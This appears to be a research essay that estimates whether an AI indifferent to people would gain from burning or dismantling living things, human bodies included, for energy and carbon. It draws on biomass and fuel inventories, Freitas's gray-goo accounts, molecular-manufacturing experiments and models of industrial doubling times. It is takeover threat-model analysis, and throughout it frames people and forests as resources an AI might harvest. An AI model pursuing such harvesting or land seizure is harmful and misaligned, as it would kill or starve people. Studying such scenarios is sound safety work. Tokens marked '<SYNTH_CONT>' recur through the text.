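Land organisms hold an average of 3.2 kg of carbon per square metre, which would release 120 MJ if burned. Clamons's figures imply that the average square metre of the Earth's surface receives about 15 MJ of sunlight a day, and land receives slightly more, at around 16 MJ. The energy in land organisms therefore equals seven to eight days of sunlight, or about five if the roots are left in the ground. Over the whole globe, including the ocean, living things hold about 41 MJ per square metre, or nearly three days of sunlight.

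So Soares remembered the right order of magnitude for land. The number could arguably be higher, because "collecting" sunlight suggests a solar panel, which converts a smaller share of its energy into electricity than a wood-burning power station does. A power station working at 40% efficiency would turn 120 MJ of wood into 48 MJ of electricity. A panel working at 20% makes about 3.2 MJ a day from one square metre of sunlight, so it would take 15 days to produce the same amount.

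The average also hides very large differences between places:

| Surface | Carbon in living things (kg per square metre) | Energy (MJ per square metre) | Sunlight with the same energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense tropical forest | 15 | 570 | 5 weeks |
| Average land | 3.2 | 120 | 7–8 days |
| Cropland | 0.6 | 24 | 1.5 days |
| Ocean | 0.02 | 0.6 | 1 hour |

The cropland figure divides the 10 Gt C that Bar-On and colleagues estimate for all crops by about 16 million square kilometres of fields. Most of the energy an AI could get by burning living things is in the tropics and the northern forests, and very little is in the farmland that feeds people.

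Freitas had reached the tenfold ratio in 2000. He assumed 10 kg of living matter per square metre of land and about 10 MJ of recoverable energy per kilogram, which gives 100 MJ. He compared this with at most 10 MJ of sunlight, counting only visible light over an eight-hour day. His biomass figure is close to the modern one, but his sunlight figure is low, mainly because he left out infrared light, which carries about half of the Sun's energy.

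His total for the whole planet is much less reliable. He estimated that burning the biosphere would release about 10²³ joules (100,000 EJ), which is nearly five times too high. It also conflicts with his own figure of 100 MJ per square metre, which gives only 15,000 EJ when multiplied by the area of the land.

Two mistakes and some rounding account for the difference. Freitas started from 1,100 Gt C of biomass, twice the modern estimate. He then converted that carbon into 5,000 Gt of living matter, assuming organisms are 23% carbon, and multiplied by 19 MJ per kilogram. But 23% is the carbon content of living tissue including its water, while 19 MJ is the energy in a kilogram of dry wood, which is about half carbon. Together, these figures imply that living matter releases 83 MJ per kilogram of carbon. Even methane, which has more hydrogen per carbon atom than any other hydrocarbon, releases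 only about 74 MJ. This second mistake more than doubles the answer, which he then rounded up to 10²³ J. It also inflates the heat he expected from a rapid harvest.

### Coal, uranium and seawater

An AI could get fuel from many sources. Rogner and colleagues surveyed the world's fossil fuels and uranium, using production figures up to 2005. The table compares their estimates with the energy in the biosphere. The ranges reflect disagreement in the literature, and the largest uncertainty is in unconventional gas, such as shale gas.

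| Store of energy | Energy (EJ) | Time it would last at 2025 rates of use | Compared with all living things |
|---|---|---|---|
| All people | 3 | 2 days | 1 part in 7,000 |
| All living things | 21,000 | 35 years | 1 |
| Coal reserves | 17,000–21,000 | 29–35 years | 0.8–1 times |
| All fossil fuel reserves | 51,000–108,000 | 85–180 years | 2.4–5 times |
| Fossil fuel resources | 350,000–590,000 | 590–980 years | 17–28 times |
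| Uranium reserves, in ordinary reactors | 2,400 | 4 years | 0.1 times |
| Uranium reserves, in breeder reactors | 120,000–144,000 | 200–240 years | 6–7 times |
| Deuterium in the ocean | 16 trillion | 27 billion years | 750 million times |
| One year of sunlight at the surface | 3.9 million | 6,500 years | 190 times |

Schramski and colleagues give a lower estimate of recoverable fossil fuels, below 40,000 EJ. The two estimates differ mostly because of unconventional gas, without which the reserves in Rogner and colleagues' survey total between 31,000 and 41,000 EJ. By either estimate, fossil fuels hold more energy than all living things.

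People have already extracted more energy in fossil fuels than they would get by burning every living thing on Earth today. By 2005 they had extracted about 16,500 EJ of coal, oil and gas, according to Rogner and colleagues, and they have extracted roughly 9,000 EJ since then, for a total of some 25,000 EJ. That energy built most of modern industry, so a store of this size is not trivial, but putting it to use took machines, mines and many decades.

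Uranium would supply less energy than the biosphere if AI systems used it the way people do now. Ordinary reactors split less than 1% of mined uranium. Breeder reactors turn much of the rest into plutonium, which they can also split, and Rogner and colleagues estimate that this would yield 50 to 60 times as much energy from the same uranium. They also estimate that ores too poor to mine today, and other dilute sources, could supply more than 2.6 million EJ even without breeders.

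The deuterium in the ocean could supply far more energy than all of these. Deuterium is a heavy form of hydrogen that accounts for about one in 6,400 hydrogen atoms, and fusing two deuterium nuclei releases energy. Fusing all the deuterium in a litre of seawater would release about 11,000 MJ, as much as burning more than 300 litres of petrol. Nobody has built a commercial fusion power station, and deuterium alone is harder to fuse than the deuterium-tritium mixture most projects use, but a much more capable engineer might manage it.

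Human bodies contain deuterium too. The 7 kg of hydrogen in a 70 kg adult includes about 2 grams of it, and fusing that would release over a thousand times as much energy as burning the body. An AI with fusion reactors would therefore get the most energy from a person's water. But seawater has almost the same concentration of deuterium, and the ocean contains several billion times as much of it as all living people combined.

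### A stock beside a flow

The biosphere holds a modest amount of energy that an AI could use only once, and sunlight delivers that much every few days. No AI could catch all the sunlight, but Rogner and colleagues estimate that solar technology could practically collect between 62,000 and 280,000 EJ of it a year, before conversion losses. The energy in the whole biosphere equals only one to four months of that collection.

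A square metre of solar panel that takes 15 days to match the electricity from burning a square metre of vegetation might work for 30 years, producing about 700 times as much electricity in total. If an AI must clear a forest to make room for panels, the wood provides a little extra energy, but the land is worth far more.

The energy in living things is large compared with what existing solar panels absorb. Clamons estimates that the world's solar industry absorbs sunlight at about 1,200 gigawatts, or 38 EJ a year, and at that rate it would take about 550 years to absorb the 21,000 EJ that living things hold. An AI that had just begun to build its own industry would be short of panels, so that energy would not be negligible to it.

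Even then, it would have to compare wood with coal. Coal reserves hold about as much energy as the entire biosphere, in seams often several metres thick, and people have already built the mines, railways and power stations to use them. Wood is spread across a third of the world's land at a few kilograms per square metre. Freshly cut wood holds about half as much energy per kilogram as coal. An AI could burn both, and whether wood would speed up its growth depends on how quickly the AI could collect it.

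Biomass would be most useful as fuel for machines that work far from any power supply, as Freitas's tiny robots would. Larger machines might also burn wood in a remote forest, at night or in winter, because it would be the fuel at hand, as it was for steam engines on the frontier. This advantage would be local, and trees would be a better source than people, who are scattered, mostly water and can flee.

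The biosphere is worth more to people than its energy content suggests. Schramski and colleagues call living biomass the most critical store of energy for humans, though it holds less energy than fossil fuels, and argue that nothing can replace it because all human food comes from it. People eat about 25 EJ a year, around 1% of the energy plants store each year. An AI that doesn't eat could get the same energy from less than four hours of the sunlight that solar technology could practically collect.

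## What it takes to turn organisms into industrial material

Turning a standing forest or a shoal of fish into industrial material means gathering the organisms, drying them, separating the wanted elements and making those into a product. Timber, charcoal, bioenergy and rendering companies already do parts of this work, so their experience gives a rough price for each step.

### Gathering and drying

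Harvesting trees takes very little energy. The machines that fell a cubic metre of wood and carry it to the roadside burn about two litres of diesel, or roughly 70 MJ, while the wood holds about 9,000 MJ. Trucking it 100 km to a mill takes about as much energy again, so the two steps together use less than 2% of the energy in the wood. People cut around four billion cubic metres a year, containing about 1 Gt of carbon, and burn roughly half of the wood.

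Trees are easy to gather because they stand still and close together. If people were spread evenly over the world's land, each square kilometre would hold less than three tonnes of human bodies, while the same area holds an average of 3,200 tonnes of carbon in living things. Even in a city with 20,000 inhabitants per square kilometre, human bodies contain at most about 0.2 kg of carbon per square metre, a third as much as a field of crops.

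Sea life is harder still to collect. It averages only 17 grams of carbon under each square metre of surface. If all of it lived in the top 100 metres, each cubic metre of that water would hold about 0.17 grams of living carbon, with an energy content of about 6 kilojoules. Pushing that cubic metre through a filter at a tenth of atmospheric pressure would take 10 kilojoules, so straining the open sea for plankton would use more energy than it yielded. Whales can feed this way only by seeking out dense swarms.

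Drying organisms also takes energy. Heating a kilogram of water from room temperature and boiling it away takes about 2.6 MJ. Fresh wood is about half water, so drying a tonne of it takes about 1,300 MJ, or 14% of the energy in the wood. Companies that make wood pellets for power stations use roughly this much energy for drying, usually by burning bark and offcuts. If the 66 kg man in Cole's study was 60% water, drying his body would take about 100 MJ, a sixth of the energy in it.

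By the same arithmetic, anything that is more than 88% water takes more energy to boil dry than it releases when burned. Jellyfish and some seaweeds contain more water than that. A harvester could press water out, reuse the heat in the steam or dry the material in the sun, but each takes extra equipment or time.

### Separating the elements

Dry wood is about half carbon, and most of the rest is oxygen. Charcoal makers heat wood without air, which drives off the oxygen and hydrogen as steam, gas and tar, along with about half the carbon. From 100 kg of fresh wood, a good kiln produces about 15 kg of charcoal containing 12 kg of carbon.

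Charcoal's main industrial use has been making iron. Iron ore is iron combined with oxygen, and hot carbon removes the oxygen. Some Brazilian ironworks still use charcoal. Each tonne of iron takes about 0.7 tonnes of charcoal, which is made from over two tonnes of dry wood. At that rate, smelting the 1.6 billion tonnes of iron mined each year would take wood containing about 2 Gt of carbon, twice as much as people now cut for all purposes. Most countries switched long ago to coke, which is coal baked to drive off its gases, because coal was more plentiful and because charcoal crumbles under a tall column of ore, which limits the size of the furnace. Hardly any of the carbon ends up in the iron, so the wood is used up in making steel and supplies almost none of its material.

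Animal rendering is the existing industry closest to harvesting people. Renderers cook slaughterhouse waste, which is typically about 60% water, to drive off the water and separate the fat from the protein and bone. They sell the fat for soap and fuel and the rest as feed and fertiliser. The business works because slaughterhouses have already gathered the material and need to get rid of it. An AI that wanted fat or phosphate from wild animals or people would have to gather the bodies itself.

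### Carbon that arrives with its own fuel

Despite these drawbacks, living matter has one advantage in that its carbon is already reduced. Carbon from air, seawater or limestone comes as carbon dioxide or a compound of it, and splitting carbon dioxide takes at least as much energy as burning the resulting carbon would release. Freitas puts this minimum at about 33 MJ per kilogram for carbon in the form of diamond. It follows from the conservation of energy, so better engineering can't lower it.

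Obtaining the carbon dioxide takes additional energy. Releasing it from limestone by heating takes about 15 MJ per kilogram of carbon. Extracting it from air takes at least 1.6 MJ in theory, and existing facilities use at least ten times that. The theoretical minimum for surface seawater is about the same as for air, because the two are close to equilibrium, but an AI would have to process 36 tonnes of seawater for each kilogram of carbon.

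| Source of carbon | Energy to spend (MJ per kg of carbon) | Energy the carbon brings with it (MJ per kg of carbon) |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | less than 1, for mining | 36–40 |
| Fresh wood | about 5, for drying | 38 |
| Air | at least 34 | 0 |
| Seawater | at least 34, plus pumping | 0 |
| Limestone | about 48 | 0 |

The figures for wood count all its carbon, including the half that charcoal makers lose as gas and tar, which an AI could burn for heat.

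Getting solid carbon from wood appears to take less energy than making it from air. Making as much solid carbon from air as living things hold on an average square metre of land would take at least 110 MJ, the theoretical minimum. Solar panels covering that square metre would take 34 days to supply this much energy, and perhaps two or three times as long to supply what the process would need in practice.

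Biomass has no such advantage over coal. Coal contains far less water for the same energy, and a seam one metre thick holds about 900 kg of carbon under each square metre of land, nearly 300 times the average amount held in living things on the same area.

### Freitas's accounts

Freitas's study of ecophagy is mostly an exercise in accounting, with one account for materials and one for energy.

For materials, he compared the composition of three published designs for microscopic machine parts with that of the Earth's crust and of the human body, which he used to represent living things. The last column of the table divides the share of each element that a design needs by its share in the body or the crust, whichever is richer in it. A result of 19 means the machines would have to process 19 kg of that source for every kilogram they built.

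| Element | Share of the designs | Share of a human body | Share of the crust | Kilograms to process per kilogram built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 20–58% | 23% | 0.03% | 1–3 |
| Silicon | 4–53% | 0.03% | 28% | 1–2 |
| Oxygen | 4–7% | 61% | 47% | 1 |
| Hydrogen | 0.6–1.4% | 10% | 0.1% | 1 |
| Nitrogen | 4–25% | 1.3% | 0.005% | 3–19 |
| Phosphorus | 0–9% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0–13 |
| Fluorine | 0–0.8% | 0.004% | 0.03% | 0–26 |
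| Sulphur | 4–8% | 0.2% | 0.05% | 19–41 |

Organisms have about as much carbon as these machines need, but their composition differs in almost every other element. Two of the three designs are more than half silicon. Extracting one kilogram of silicon would take nearly four tonnes of human bodies, but less than four kilograms of ordinary rock. Aluminium and titanium, which Freitas considered as alternatives to carbon, are nearly absent from bodies. Even machines designed to consume organisms would therefore also have to mine rock.

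Sulphur is the scarcest element on his list, and he thought the shortage could make the machines take up to 41 times as long to copy themselves. That would be a serious problem for microscopic machines confined to leaves and soil, but much less so for an industry, since oil refineries already remove large amounts of sulphur from fuel, and gypsum, a common rock, is 19% sulphur. The nitrogen shortage is also less serious than it looks, because the table leaves out the nitrogen in the air.

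The energy account is tighter. Freitas borrowed an estimate from K. Eric Drexler, the American engineer who popularised the idea of molecular machines in the 1980s, that building a kilogram of carbon-rich product would turn about 100 MJ into heat. Living matter holds only 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon, so the machines would have to burn much of the carbon they collected in order to build with the rest. Suppose they are pure carbon, and that a fraction *f* of what they collect goes into new machines:

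- Burning the remainder releases 38 × (1 − *f*) MJ per kilogram collected.
- The part they build with releases only about 5 × *f*, because solid carbon keeps 33 of its 38 MJ.
- Construction uses up 100 × *f*.

The energy budget balances when *f* is about 0.29, so about 70% of the carbon would be released as carbon dioxide unless sunlight supplied extra energy. Freitas recognized that chemical energy alone might not be enough to convert everything, but his estimate of the machines' final mass still counted all the carbon.

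He made a similar calculation for machines made of silicon, aluminium, iron and other elements common in rock, with no material from living things. Their growth would depend on energy, because most rock has already combined with oxygen and so contains almost no fuel. By his calculation, if they covered all land and used 30% of the visible sunlight, they would equal the weight of the living world in 2.6 years. The modern figure for biomass shortens this to about 15 months.

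Hal Finney, an American programmer known for his work on cryptography, replied within weeks. In *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), he welcomed the numerical estimates but objected to the assumptions behind them, mainly the figure of 100 MJ per kilogram. Drexler had given that figure for systems that made no special effort to save energy, and had suggested that 0.1 MJ might be possible in theory. Freitas expected waste heat to stretch the process over about seven months, and Finney pointed out that 10 MJ per kilogram would shorten this to about three weeks. In the energy account above, the same change would let the machines build with nearly 90% of the carbon instead of 29%.

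Finney also complained that Freitas's machines were less efficient than plants, which, by Freitas's own figure, use 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon. The comparison is weaker than it looks because that figure matches the energy in plant tissue, so it seems to measure the energy plants store and not the energy they waste. Clamons estimates that about a tenth of the light plants absorb for photosynthesis ends up in new tissue, which implies that they lose more than 300 MJ per kilogram of carbon they fix. Finney's stronger point was that nobody knew the right number, which makes any estimate of the yield very uncertain.

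His other objection was that noticing such machines does not by itself stop them. Freitas and Merkle (2004) report in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that Bill Joy, a computer scientist who wanted to halt research of this kind, went further and called Freitas's proposed defences "outlandishly dangerous".

### What machines are made of today

Freitas valued organisms highly because he assumed machines made largely of carbon, but today's factories, power lines, vehicles and computers consist mainly of steel, concrete, aluminium, copper, glass and silicon. All human bodies together would supply only as much iron or copper as mines produce in minutes. By Freitas's figures, they contain about 110,000 tonnes of silicon, the amount in 400,000 tonnes of ordinary rock, which a modest quarry produces in about a year.

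The two exceptions are carbon for making plastic, and wood. Industry makes over 400 million tonnes of plastic a year, mostly from oil and gas, and all human bodies together contain enough carbon for two to three months of that output. Wood is useful without any chemical processing. Its structural fibres can be stronger for their weight than steel, as the chemistry blogger bhauth points out in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*. An AI might well cut timber for buildings and scaffolding, as people do.

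Neither use would make the living world a major source of industrial material. For that, an AI would have to be able to make most of its machinery out of carbon, which requires technology that nobody has built.

### Whether carbon could replace metal

The technology is *atomically precise manufacturing*, which means building objects by putting atoms or small groups of atoms in chosen positions. Drexler made the technical case for it in his book *Nanosystems* (1992). Diamond is very stiff and strong, and its carbon atoms can also form tubes, sheets and electrical conductors. A factory that could position carbon atoms precisely might make motors, computers and structural parts from one cheap element. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, reports "little consensus about its feasibility" in its overview *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*.

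Scientists who reviewed molecular manufacturing for the US National Academies in 2006 did not rule it out. They called the theoretical work "visionary engineering analysis", according to the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. They found no experimental results good enough to predict whether it would work, and recommended doing the experiments.

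The first attempts went badly. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, describes them. Freitas and Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, set up the Nanofactory Collaboration to build a working system, which they hoped to sell by 2030. They simulated a tool for placing pairs of carbon atoms on a diamond surface, and in early runs the better version failed four times out of five. In later, more detailed simulations it succeeded every time, a result titotal doubted. The project's only laboratory team gave up on diamond after ten months, largely because the surface is extremely hard to image, so nobody could check whether an atom had landed in the right place. titotal guessed that the technology was at least 60 years away at the 2023 rate of research, if it was possible at all. That forecast is a poor guide to how long an AI far more capable than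 people would need, since it might do the research much faster.

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) have since made progress. Their paper, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, reports experiments at CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, and has Freitas and Merkle among its co-authors. They worked at about −269 °C on silicon, which is easier to image than diamond. They first removed two hydrogen atoms from a chosen spot on the surface, then pressed a specially made molecule against the spot and separated the two, leaving a pair of carbon atoms behind. This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. They arranged nine pairs in an X, and in other experiments attached a second pair to the first to make a chain of four carbon atoms.

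Machines can therefore put carbon atoms where engineers want them and bond them to each other by mechanical force, but it is still unclear whether anyone could do this on an industrial scale. The X, the largest pattern the team describes, contains only 18 carbon atoms. If each transfer succeeds 93% of the time, nine in a row would all succeed about half the time, and 100 in a row about once in 1,400 tries. A single gram of carbon contains some 50 billion trillion atoms. Each transfer also uses up one molecule that chemists have to make in advance, so turning wood or flesh into a supply of such molecules would be a separate industry.

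The most detailed chemical objection comes from bhauth, in *grey goo is unlikely* (2023). Adding carbon to diamond requires extremely reactive intermediate compounds, which would destroy any enzyme that tried to handle them. The process therefore needs a high vacuum, which bhauth thinks a microscopic machine could not maintain. Growth would also stall for lack of scarce elements, as algae growth often does for lack of iron. Critics replied that the essay rules out each design separately and ignores combinations that might avoid several problems at once, and that simulated tools for placing carbon don't resemble enzymes. The Canadian experiments support the last point, but they took place inside a large, deeply chilled microscope, so they don't show that a microscopic machine could provide the same conditions for itself.

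So bhauth's objections apply mainly to machines that roam and feed on what they find, and much less to a factory with pumps and power lines. Freitas notes that ecophagy presupposes assemblers that copy themselves at room temperature, over many generations, without errors. Each tiny machine would have to move, protect itself, carry its own instructions, break down whatever it found into simple chemicals and build copies. In a factory, other equipment can do everything except the building. Drexler had come to prefer factories too. Phys.org's *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reported him saying that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need self-copying machines, and he later called the gray goo scenarios "popular fantasies".

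The value of living things as a carbon source depends largely on which of the two designs is used. A free-roaming machine has to use what is within reach, but a factory could be supplied with whatever carbon was easiest to process. The Nanofactory Collaboration lists simple molecules such as natural gas, propane or acetylene as its main input. Natural gas is mostly methane, which is 75% carbon by weight, needs no drying, and contains nearly twice as much energy per kilogram of carbon as wood.

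## How much time harvesting the biosphere would save

The strongest argument for harvesting living things is that it would save time. The biosphere holds enough energy to run today's world for 35 years, but an industry a hundred times larger would use it up in about four months. An AI with any use for that energy would therefore want it early.

In *But why would the AI kill us*, Soares suggests that burning the biosphere could speed up the AI's thinking, its engineering or the launch of its space probes. The expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so probes that left sooner would reach more of them. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, regards the gain as negligible. To judge between them, we need to know how much time a harvest would save, which depends on how fast an AI's industry could grow without one.

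### How fast an industry can copy itself

A *self-reproducing industry* is one whose machines can build and run everything needed to make more of the same machines. Mines, smelters, factories and power stations can do this together, so no single robot has to copy itself. The industry's *doubling time* is how long it takes to double in size. Today's industry can't grow this way because every new factory needs workers, who can't be manufactured. An AI that could control robots as well as people control their hands would remove that limit and start an *industrial expansion*, in which machines build more machines.

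In the Forethought research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would at first double about once a year. The most recent doubling took six years. Their first method starts from American manufacturers, which own about two dollars of buildings and equipment for every dollar of value they add in a year. This suggests a doubling time of two years, which Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could cut to a year or six months. For their second method, they imagined a $100,000 humanoid robot that does $240,000 of work a year. It would pay for itself in five months, but the need to build factories for the extra robots would stretch the doubling time to about a year.

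They expect growth to speed up as engineers learn to make robots more cheaply. Based on the history of other industries, they guess that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. They base their estimate of the eventual speed on biology. Fruit flies can double in number within days and rats in about six weeks, so machines with brains might grow at similar rates. This is a loose argument, since flies can't build power stations, but engineered machines might also grow faster than flies.

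Damon Binder, a researcher at the American funder Coefficient Giving, has made more detailed estimates from *input-output tables*, which are government records of what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity, ore and machinery that go into aluminium. Using the American tables for 2017, Binder calculated how fast the economy could grow if robots and computers replaced human workers and the economy reinvested everything it made. His method, which the mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the 1930s, finds the mix of industries that grows fastest. The mix matters because steel mills need machinery and machinery makers need steel, so an economy with too many of one has to build more of the other first.

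*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) estimates a doubling time of roughly nine to fourteen months, after allowing for poorer ores and construction time. It assumes no new technology beyond what replaces the workers. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (2026) drops things that only human workers need, such as offices and payroll departments. It also allows cheaper equipment that wears out sooner and brings back some older production methods that used more labour and less machinery. These changes shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months.

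Few economists expect anything like this soon. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, although they expect AI's abilities to keep improving fast. The disagreement is mostly about whether AI will take over all production in that time. Trammell and Korinek find that growth would rise dramatically if machines could make more machines without people, and an AI in a position to harvest the biosphere could presumably do that.

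### Energy payback time

Energy supply is one of the slowest parts of such an industry to expand. The *energy payback time* of a power system is how long it must run to produce the energy it took to build. A solar panel that takes 100 MJ to make and delivers 10 MJ a day has an energy payback time of ten days. An industry powered only by such panels can't grow faster than its panels can supply the energy to make more of them, even if nothing else limits its growth.

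Other industries have payback times too. A machine-tool factory's payback time, for instance, is how long it takes to produce as many machine tools as went into building and supplying it. The table gives Binder's estimates for present technology without human workers. The first column of figures is for an economy that burns fossil fuels, and the second is for one that runs on electricity from today's solar panels.

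| Industry | Payback time with fossil fuels | Payback time with solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electricity | 30 days | 19 months |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| **Doubling time of the whole economy** | **7 months** | **17 months** |

The whole economy doubles more slowly than one would expect from any single payback time, because every industry also has to supply the others. With fossil fuels, the economy can grow at a rate of at most 1.15 a year, enough to roughly triple in twelve months.

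Solar power does so badly here because manufacturers build panels to last for decades, and an industry that doubles every few months gains little from that durability. Binder therefore designed a minimal solar system that lasts one year. Its panel is a plastic film, much like the sheeting that farmers spread over soil, and weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Nobody yet makes such panels on a large scale. The system also has batteries that store energy by turning iron ore into iron, and 1,000 km of power lines.

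The complete system takes about 0.9 MJ to build for each watt it delivers on average, so it generates that much energy in 900,000 seconds, or a little over ten days. An industry also needs energy to build factories. An aluminium smelting cell takes 16 days to handle as much energy as went into making it, and a plant that makes power electronics takes 151. Binder estimates that, with factories and construction delays included, the power supply could double every 16 days. Other versions of the design give doubling times from ten days to about a month.

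These are limits set by energy alone. The robots and computer chips might well take longer, since their supply chains are much more complicated.

### What the harvest could pay for

Suppose an AI wanted to build enough solar panels to deliver 6 million gigawatts, which would cover roughly all the world's land. At 0.9 MJ per watt, building them would take 5,400 EJ, around a quarter of the energy in all living things.

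Harvesting biomass might appeal to an AI that had to clear land for solar panels anyway, because the organisms on the land could supply energy to build the panels. The panels on a square metre of land would deliver about 40 watts on average, so the whole system would take 36 MJ to build. The plants and other organisms on an average square metre hold 120 MJ, enough to build panels for more than three times the area. A dense tropical forest could supply enough for about sixteen times its area, but a field of crops would supply only two thirds of the energy needed for its own panels.

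Living things could also provide the carbon for the plastic. Building the full 6 million gigawatts would take about 22 Gt of carbon, or 4% of the carbon in living things. All human bodies would supply less than half a per cent of that 22 Gt. The system would also need about 5 billion tonnes of copper, over five times present reserves, and harvesting organisms would supply very little of it.

But fossil fuels could supply the same energy and carbon. Their reserves hold 9 to 20 times the energy needed for all those panels, and coal reserves alone hold at least three times the energy needed. Fossil fuel reserves also contain about 1,000 Gt of carbon.

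### An upper limit on the time saved

More fuel speeds up growth only if a lack of energy is limiting it. In Binder's model, making all energy free raises the maximum growth rate from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year. At that point, growth is limited by how fast industries such as machine tools and steel can copy themselves. The doubling time falls from 7.2 months to 5.5, so free energy saves about seven weeks per doubling.

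A harvest could supply free energy for only so long. If energy use starts at today's 600 EJ a year and grows in step with the economy, we can work out when the biosphere would run out:

- At a growth rate of 1.5, total energy use after *t* years is 400 × (e^(1.5*t*) − 1) EJ.
- This reaches 21,000 EJ after about 2.7 years, when the economy is 53 times its present size.
- At a growth rate of 1.15, the economy would take about 3.5 years to reach that size.

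The harvest would save the difference, about ten months. Burning every human body on the same terms would save about half a day.

Ten months is a very generous estimate of the time that harvesting the biosphere would save. It assumes that the energy takes no resources to collect, convert or deliver, whereas wood needs harvesting machines, trucks and power stations. If the AI left roots and underground microbes alone, it would save about eight months and still have to cut roughly 140 times as much wood a year as people do now. The machines would have to come from the same steelworks and machine-tool factories that were already limiting growth.

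The calculation also treats the harvest as the only alternative to paying for energy. The economy that grows at 1.15 a year burns fossil fuels, which it can keep extracting for some time. Suppose that living things are as cheap to gather and burn as coal, and that the AI switches to today's solar panels once all its fuel is gone. Burning the biosphere then puts off the switch, and the time this saves depends on how much other fuel there is:

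| Fossil fuel available | Energy (EJ) | Time saved by burning all living things as well |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves, low estimate | 51,000 | 5 months |
| Reserves, high estimate | 108,000 | 2½ months |
| Resources, low estimate | 350,000 | 4 weeks |
| Resources, high estimate | 590,000 | 2 weeks |

If an AI could build Binder's minimal system, which uses better panels, and put the world's present energy supply into making more of it, eight doublings would raise its power supply to 6 million gigawatts in a little over four months. Burning living things could save only part of that time. If some other industry grew more slowly than the power supply, the AI would already have spare energy, and extra fuel would save even less time. An AI that began with 1% of the world's energy would need about three and a half more months, but it would also have far fewer machines for clearing forests.

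The savings are so small partly because growth compounds. A large stock of fuel moves an expanding industry ahead by a few doublings at most, and each doubling is short. Binder's model of the first years of an expansion, in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (2026), shows the same effect with money. Output doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of national income into an automated industry every year, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1%.

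In the same model, an AI that dismantled American buildings and equipment for parts, worth about $50 trillion, would bring the first doubling of energy output forward by a few months at most, even if nothing went to waste. One reason is that the model doesn't let people's living standards fall, so most of the buildings and equipment have to stay in use. Another is that much of what is left over is housing, which is of little use for making factories. An indifferent AI could gain more by ignoring the limit on living standards, but the second reason would still apply.

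### Where the limit might fail

An AI racing a rival would care about a lead of a few months. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that if production doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. At that rate, a five-month lead means about a third more, which could decide a war. An AI that spared a forest might also lose it to a competitor. An AI therefore has a reason to burn forests, but hardly any reason to burn people, because that would gain it only about half a day, which adds about 0.1% to production.

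Machines that copy themselves very quickly might also rely on living things. Some algae double every couple of hours in good conditions, and Binder can't rule out doubling times of several days for tiny machines that do all their work on the spot, without power lines. Machines that doubled faster than that, as Freitas's robots would, could soon need energy more quickly than sunlight supplies it, and the nearest stored energy would be in the plants around them. Using it would still save them little time, because even a dense tropical forest holds only about five weeks' worth of sunlight.

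The limit could be too low in places far from mines and power lines. The minimal solar system takes 10 days to generate the energy used to build it if the power travels 1,000 km, but 28 days if it travels 3,000 km, mostly because of the extra metal. An AI building its first factories deep in the Amazon or the Congo basin might therefore burn the wood on site for a few weeks or months, until local solar panels could supply the power.

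Using living things as material could also save time. *Part 3* assumes that the timber industry takes about 90 days to cut and mill trees that are already standing. If it had to wait a year for new growth, the highest growth rates in the model would fall by 0.15 to 0.45 per year, a loss that could be as large as the whole gain from free energy. An AI might avoid the delay by replacing timber with steel or plastic, as builders often do now. Until it had enough of those, standing forests would be more useful to it as timber than as fuel.

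## Land and sunlight taken from living things

An AI could starve everyone without harvesting any organisms if its growing industry took the land and sunlight that people need for food. A person needs about 100 watts of food, and all of humanity about 800 gigawatts, which is a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. But crops turn light into food so inefficiently that feeding one person takes a lot of land.

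### What it takes to feed a person

The world has 1.6 billion hectares of cropland, according to *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025) from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Pasture covers another 3.2 billion hectares. The cropland comes to 1,900 square metres per person, about the area of seven tennis courts. Averaged over day and night, that area receives roughly 350 kilowatts of sunlight, or 3,500 times the power in the food one person eats.

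People could survive on much less land than this. Our World in Data's *Half of the world's habitable land is used for agriculture* (2024) estimates that only half of the world's cropland grows food that people eat directly. Most of the rest feeds animals, and livestock take up 80% of all farmland but supply 17% of calories. *Photovoltaic-driven microbial protein production can use land and sunlight more efficiently* (Leger, Matassa and colleagues, 2021) averages the harvests of over 180 countries and finds that a square metre of wheat yields 1,390 kilocalories a year, rice 1,450 and maize 2,640. At those yields, and with no waste, about 540 square metres of wheat or 290 of maize would supply the 100 watts one person needs.

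Growing enough wheat for everyone would then take about 4.5 million square kilometres, or 3.5% of the world's land. So people could in theory lose nearly three quarters of their cropland and still feed everyone. But the poorest would go hungry much sooner, since food prices would rise long before everyone gave up meat.

### Crops and solar panels on the same ground

Averaged over a year, wheat yields 0.18 watts of food energy per square metre and maize yields 0.35. Solar farms produce far more power on the same kind of land. *Impacts of agrisolar co-location on the food–energy–water nexus and economic security* (Stid, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) covers 925 solar arrays built on farmland in California's Central Valley between 2008 and 2018. The large arrays produce about 14 watts of electricity per square metre, 70 times the 0.2 watts of food energy that the fields they replaced had produced.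 *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV* (Bolinger and Bolinger, 2022) reports slightly lower solar output across the United States, between 11 and 12.5 watts per square metre.

If an AI burned the crop in a power station to make electricity, the panels would deliver about 170 times as much.

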